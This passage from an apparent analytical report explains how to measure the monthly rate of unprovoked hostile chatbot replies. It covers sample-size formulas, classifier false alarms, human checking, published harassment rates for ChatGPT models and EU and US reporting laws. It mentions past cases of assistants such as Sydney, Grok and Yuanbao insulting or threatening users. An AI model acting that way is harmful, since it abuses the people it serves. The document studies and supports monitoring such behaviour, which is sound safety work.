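### The same question for hostile replies

An equivalent question for unprovoked replies could be how many conversations with a particular mainstream assistant contain a hostile reply each month, counting only conversations in which the user did nothing to provoke hostility.

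A fair measure would count hostile replies to provocation separately, as a share of the conversations in which the user provoked the assistant, so that the rate doesn't depend on how many people try. It would also take account of the order of messages, because an assistant's insult is still unprovoked if the user swears at it only afterward.

Each product needs its own figure. ChatGPT has so many users that a combined rate could hide a serious problem in a smaller assistant.

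Public data can supply part of the answer to the first question. Company figures give a rough idea of ChatGPT's total use, and provocation is rare enough that leaving it out barely changes the denominator. The second question is harder because its denominator is the small, poorly measured share of users who provoke the chatbot.

The numerator is missing for both. News databases give only a minimum count, and they record no more than one known episode of hostility towards users in any year. Mengesha and colleagues' software does not report a trend from a database with fewer than three matching incidents in either period. Hostile replies fall below that threshold, as do the two self-harm entries for 2024. The range of plausible rates is also far too wide, so the framework puts hostile replies in the fourth tier.

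The question is framed in months because a short outburst, like Grok's in July 2025, can disappear in a yearly figure. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike that reverses within a period.

### Harassment in real ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI has come closest to measuring the numerator. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, its researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations. They used the same model, with fixed instructions, to grade the last reply in each conversation, so these figures can be compared across models, unlike the scores in OpenAI's system cards.

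| Model | Dates of the conversations | Conversations | Harassment per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | August to November 2025 | about 200,000 | 32.0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | November to December 2025 | about 200,000 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 to January 2026 | about 200,000 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | about 700,000 | 63.4 |

Harassment roughly doubled from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and stayed near the higher level in later models. The samples for those two models contained an estimated 64 and 141 flagged replies, a difference too large to be sampling error.

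This may not be a rise in hostile replies, because the category covers abuse of any person or group outside the separate hate category, including abuse the user asked for. Still, the series is a reason to doubt that every new model is milder than the last.

The change may not be entirely due to the models. For a typical category of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation during the weeks one model was deployed than between one model and the next. OpenAI was also updating its standing instructions during those weeks.

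The real figures also cast doubt on OpenAI's simulations, in which a new model rewrites the last reply in old conversations. The simulated harassment rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were 38.6, 29.2 and 36.5 per 100,000, a little over half the rates the researchers later found in real use. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. OpenAI has since changed the method, but its simulated estimate of 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol could be too low for similar reasons.

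OpenAI could learn much more from this sample with little work. The table's four rows cover roughly 760 flagged replies. At half a minute each, one person could read them all in a working day and note which ones attacked the user and whether the user had provoked the attack. If privacy rules prevented that, a model could sort the replies by the same two criteria.

However, the sample leaves out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, among other things. It also covers only the Thinking models and begins two and a half years after Sydney.

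### How many conversations a trend requires

Even if someone read those flagged replies and found no unprovoked attack on a user, the true rate might not be zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no case in *n* conversations is about e^(−*pn*). This is 5% when *pn* is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

If 1.3 million conversations with one graded reply each contained no hostile replies, the upper limit on the rate would be 2.3 per million. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a rate at that limit would mean almost 6,000 hostile replies a day.

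Showing a decline takes far more data than setting a limit. With the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, each period needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

conversations, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates before and after. For a fall from one in a million to half that, the answer is 47 million, or roughly 50 million, in each period. A sample of that size would contain about 47 cases in the first period and 24 in the second. Smaller samples would contain so few cases that chance could easily produce the same difference.

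| Rate at the start | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of at least one case | Needed per period to show that the rate halved | Needed per period to show a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 470,000 | 110,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4.7 million | 1.1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 47 million | 11 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 470 million | 110 million |

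The comparison with Sydney may therefore be the easiest one to make. Sydney insulted so many testers within days that its rate of hostile replies was probably far above one in a million. If the rate was one in 10,000, about 110,000 of Microsoft's logged conversations from February 2023 and as many recent ones would be enough to show a tenfold drop. Finding out whether assistants improved further between 2024 and 2026, when hostile replies were already rare, could take tens or hundreds of millions of conversations.

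OpenAI's current method isn't designed for such rare events. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), it can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. For an entirely new kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues calculated a higher threshold of about one in 35,000, assuming that their software would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

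Fifty million conversations is still a small part of what a large developer handles. The limiting factor is the cost of classifying them, which a company could reduce by using a small model for the first pass.

The formula also assumes that hostile replies occur independently, which they don't. A faulty update can cause hundreds in an afternoon, so the sample has to be spread over every week of the period. Otherwise, even 50 million conversations from a single quiet day could miss the most important outburst. One angry conversation can also contain ten hostile replies, and counting conversations instead of replies solves that problem.

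### Checking what the classifier finds

No team can read 50 million conversations, so software has to select the ones worth reading. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, which would be very good performance. If one conversation in a million contained a hostile reply, the classifier would flag about a thousand harmless conversations for each hostile one it found.

The raw number of flags would therefore be useless for measuring the trend. Halving the true rate would reduce flags from about 1,001 per million to 1,000.5, while a software update that raised the false-alarm rate from 0.10% to 0.11% would add 100 per million.

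People therefore have to check the hits, as Zeng and colleagues did for part of the work behind their corrected estimate of abuse by users, though on a small scale. Fifty million conversations would produce about 50,000 false alarms and 50 real cases. At half a minute each, one person would need around 420 hours to read them, or ten weeks of full-time work. That would be tedious, but a company of OpenAI's size could afford it. If a stronger model first dismissed 99% of the false alarms, only about 500 would remain. However, it might also dismiss some real cases, and the two models could make the same mistakes.

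Human readers won't always agree on whether a reply is hostile. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies to people in distress were acceptable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Most people would recognise a reply that wishes the user dead as hostile, but sarcasm and condescension are harder to judge, so at least two people should read each borderline case. They shouldn't know which year or model it came from, because a reader who expects 2023 replies to be worse may grade them more harshly.

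To estimate how many hostile replies a classifier misses, researchers can plant known examples among ordinary conversations and count how many it finds. They should reword the examples, because the classifier may have seen the famous ones in training. Checking only the flagged conversations can't reveal what the classifier missed, and reading a random sample of unflagged ones wouldn't help much, since nearly all of them would be harmless.

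A classifier that misses some cases can still measure a trend. If it finds 80% of hostile replies in both periods, the estimated rates are too low but their ratio is correct. The comparison is distorted if that share changes between periods, for example because the classifier detects Bing's melodramatic threats more easily than a newer model's quiet contempt.

### What to keep constant and what to separate

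A fair measure has to apply the same definition and classifier to old and new conversations. A company that improves its classifier should rerun it on the old logs instead of just adding the new results to the old graph. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their predictions for GPT-5.4 before examining its real results. Registering the definition of a hostile reply in advance would similarly prevent a company from choosing the definition that made its trend look best.

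The best model for the rest of the design is *Who's in Charge?*, a study of a different fault. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They graded each kind of problem as none, mild, moderate or severe and published their grading prompts. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

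Hostile replies need similar grades. A sneer at someone's spelling could be mild, a direct insult moderate, and a threat or death wish severe. Without such grades, a large fall in sneers could hide a rise in death wishes. The grading would have to be more precise than in the Claude study, where more than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's. An error of one level could count a harmless reply as mildly hostile, or a mildly hostile reply as harmless.

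Their first filter would also need changes. It discarded purely technical conversations and those in which the user had malicious intent. That made sense for their purpose, but it could have removed Yuanbao's insults during a coding task and many of the hostile replies that users had provoked. The filter also missed about one in ten of the conversations it was designed to keep, those with a moderate or severe problem or risk factor.

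Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend between late 2024 and late 2025, but for this they used conversations on which users had submitted feedback. Moderate and severe problems appeared to increase, especially after May 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had changed or whether different people had started giving feedback. This bias would affect a count of hostile replies even more, since an insulted user has an obvious reason to press thumbs down. Feedback is useful for finding examples, but measuring a trend requires random samples from both periods.

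A random sample contains few long conversations, where Bing most often went wrong. OpenAI has also said it is working to strengthen safeguards in long conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the situations where rare failures are most likely and then correcting the overall estimate. Suppose 1% of conversations are very long and they produce half of all hostile replies, at an overall rate of one in a million. A sample of one million long conversations would then contain about 50 hostile replies, the same number as 50 million conversations chosen at random. Researchers would still need to put a smaller effort into short conversations, which would produce the other half of the hostile replies.

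A classifier tested in English may miss an insult in Hindi or flag friendly slang as abuse, so a fair measure would need its rates of false alarms and misses for each major language. Otherwise, as more people use chatbots in languages where the classifier misses more insults, the measured rate of hostile replies could fall even if the true rate didn't.

### Who has the data

Developers hold nearly all of the relevant conversations. OpenAI continues to monitor its categories of forbidden content after releasing a model, so it presumably has more recent harassment rates than it has published. Only Microsoft could have the Bing logs from February 2023, and it hasn't said publicly whether it kept them.

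The data developers have published about real use mostly concerns other problems. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts and 0.01% possible signs of psychosis or mania. A company can therefore measure rare events in private conversations and release the totals without exposing anyone. The procedure would be the same for hostile replies, though they are probably much rarer.

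Outsiders can roughly estimate how often a model misbehaves by using WildChat, a public log of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three recent OpenAI models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates of misbehaviour rates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. The method identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

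Researchers could use WildChat to compare current models with those from soon after Sydney, because it contains replies that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave in 2023. Current models would answer the same messages, and people would check both sets of replies for hostility without knowing which was which. Since the users' messages would be identical, any difference would come from the models. With about a million conversations, the experiment could detect a tenfold fall from a rate of one in 100,000, but not a much smaller fall. It would not cover Bing or the instructions and filters that companies add to their own apps.

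Companies could give researchers better access without publishing private chats. The Claude study had co-authors from the University of Toronto and an independent research group, and it used software that groups conversations and summarises them without revealing their text. A company could let outside researchers write the definition, choose the sample and check the replies the classifier flags, all on the company's secure computers. Outside checking is important because a developer that grades its own chatbot has an interest in calling an insult a joke.

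### What the reporting laws cover

None of the main reporting laws, which Mengesha and colleagues reviewed in 2026, would produce this measure. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems to national authorities. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must report theirs to the EU's AI Office. Nobody has to combine these reports or publish them, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. An ordinary insult would presumably not qualify.

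California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, are narrower. They apply to a handful of developers of the most advanced models and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over an AI system. Hostile replies, even in very large numbers, would not obviously trigger either law. Neither law requires the incident reports to be public.

Even a law that required companies to report every insult would produce only a count, and measuring frequency also requires data on use. Both exist for self-driving cars. American rules require companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated driving system is on, or within 30 seconds of its use. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. The distance driven rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so reported crashes per million miles fell from 9.4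 to 5.4. Mengesha and colleagues put the probability of a mitigating trend at 91%, compared with 59% for chatbots and self-harm, where they had no official count.

The most promising part of EU law for tracking hostile replies is the requirement, in the AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models, that developers monitor their products after release. Neither document specifies how to analyse the data. Regulators could ask for a short monthly table for each assistant, showing how many conversations the company sampled, how many a classifier flagged, and how many hostile replies human readers confirmed, by severity and by whether the user had provoked them.
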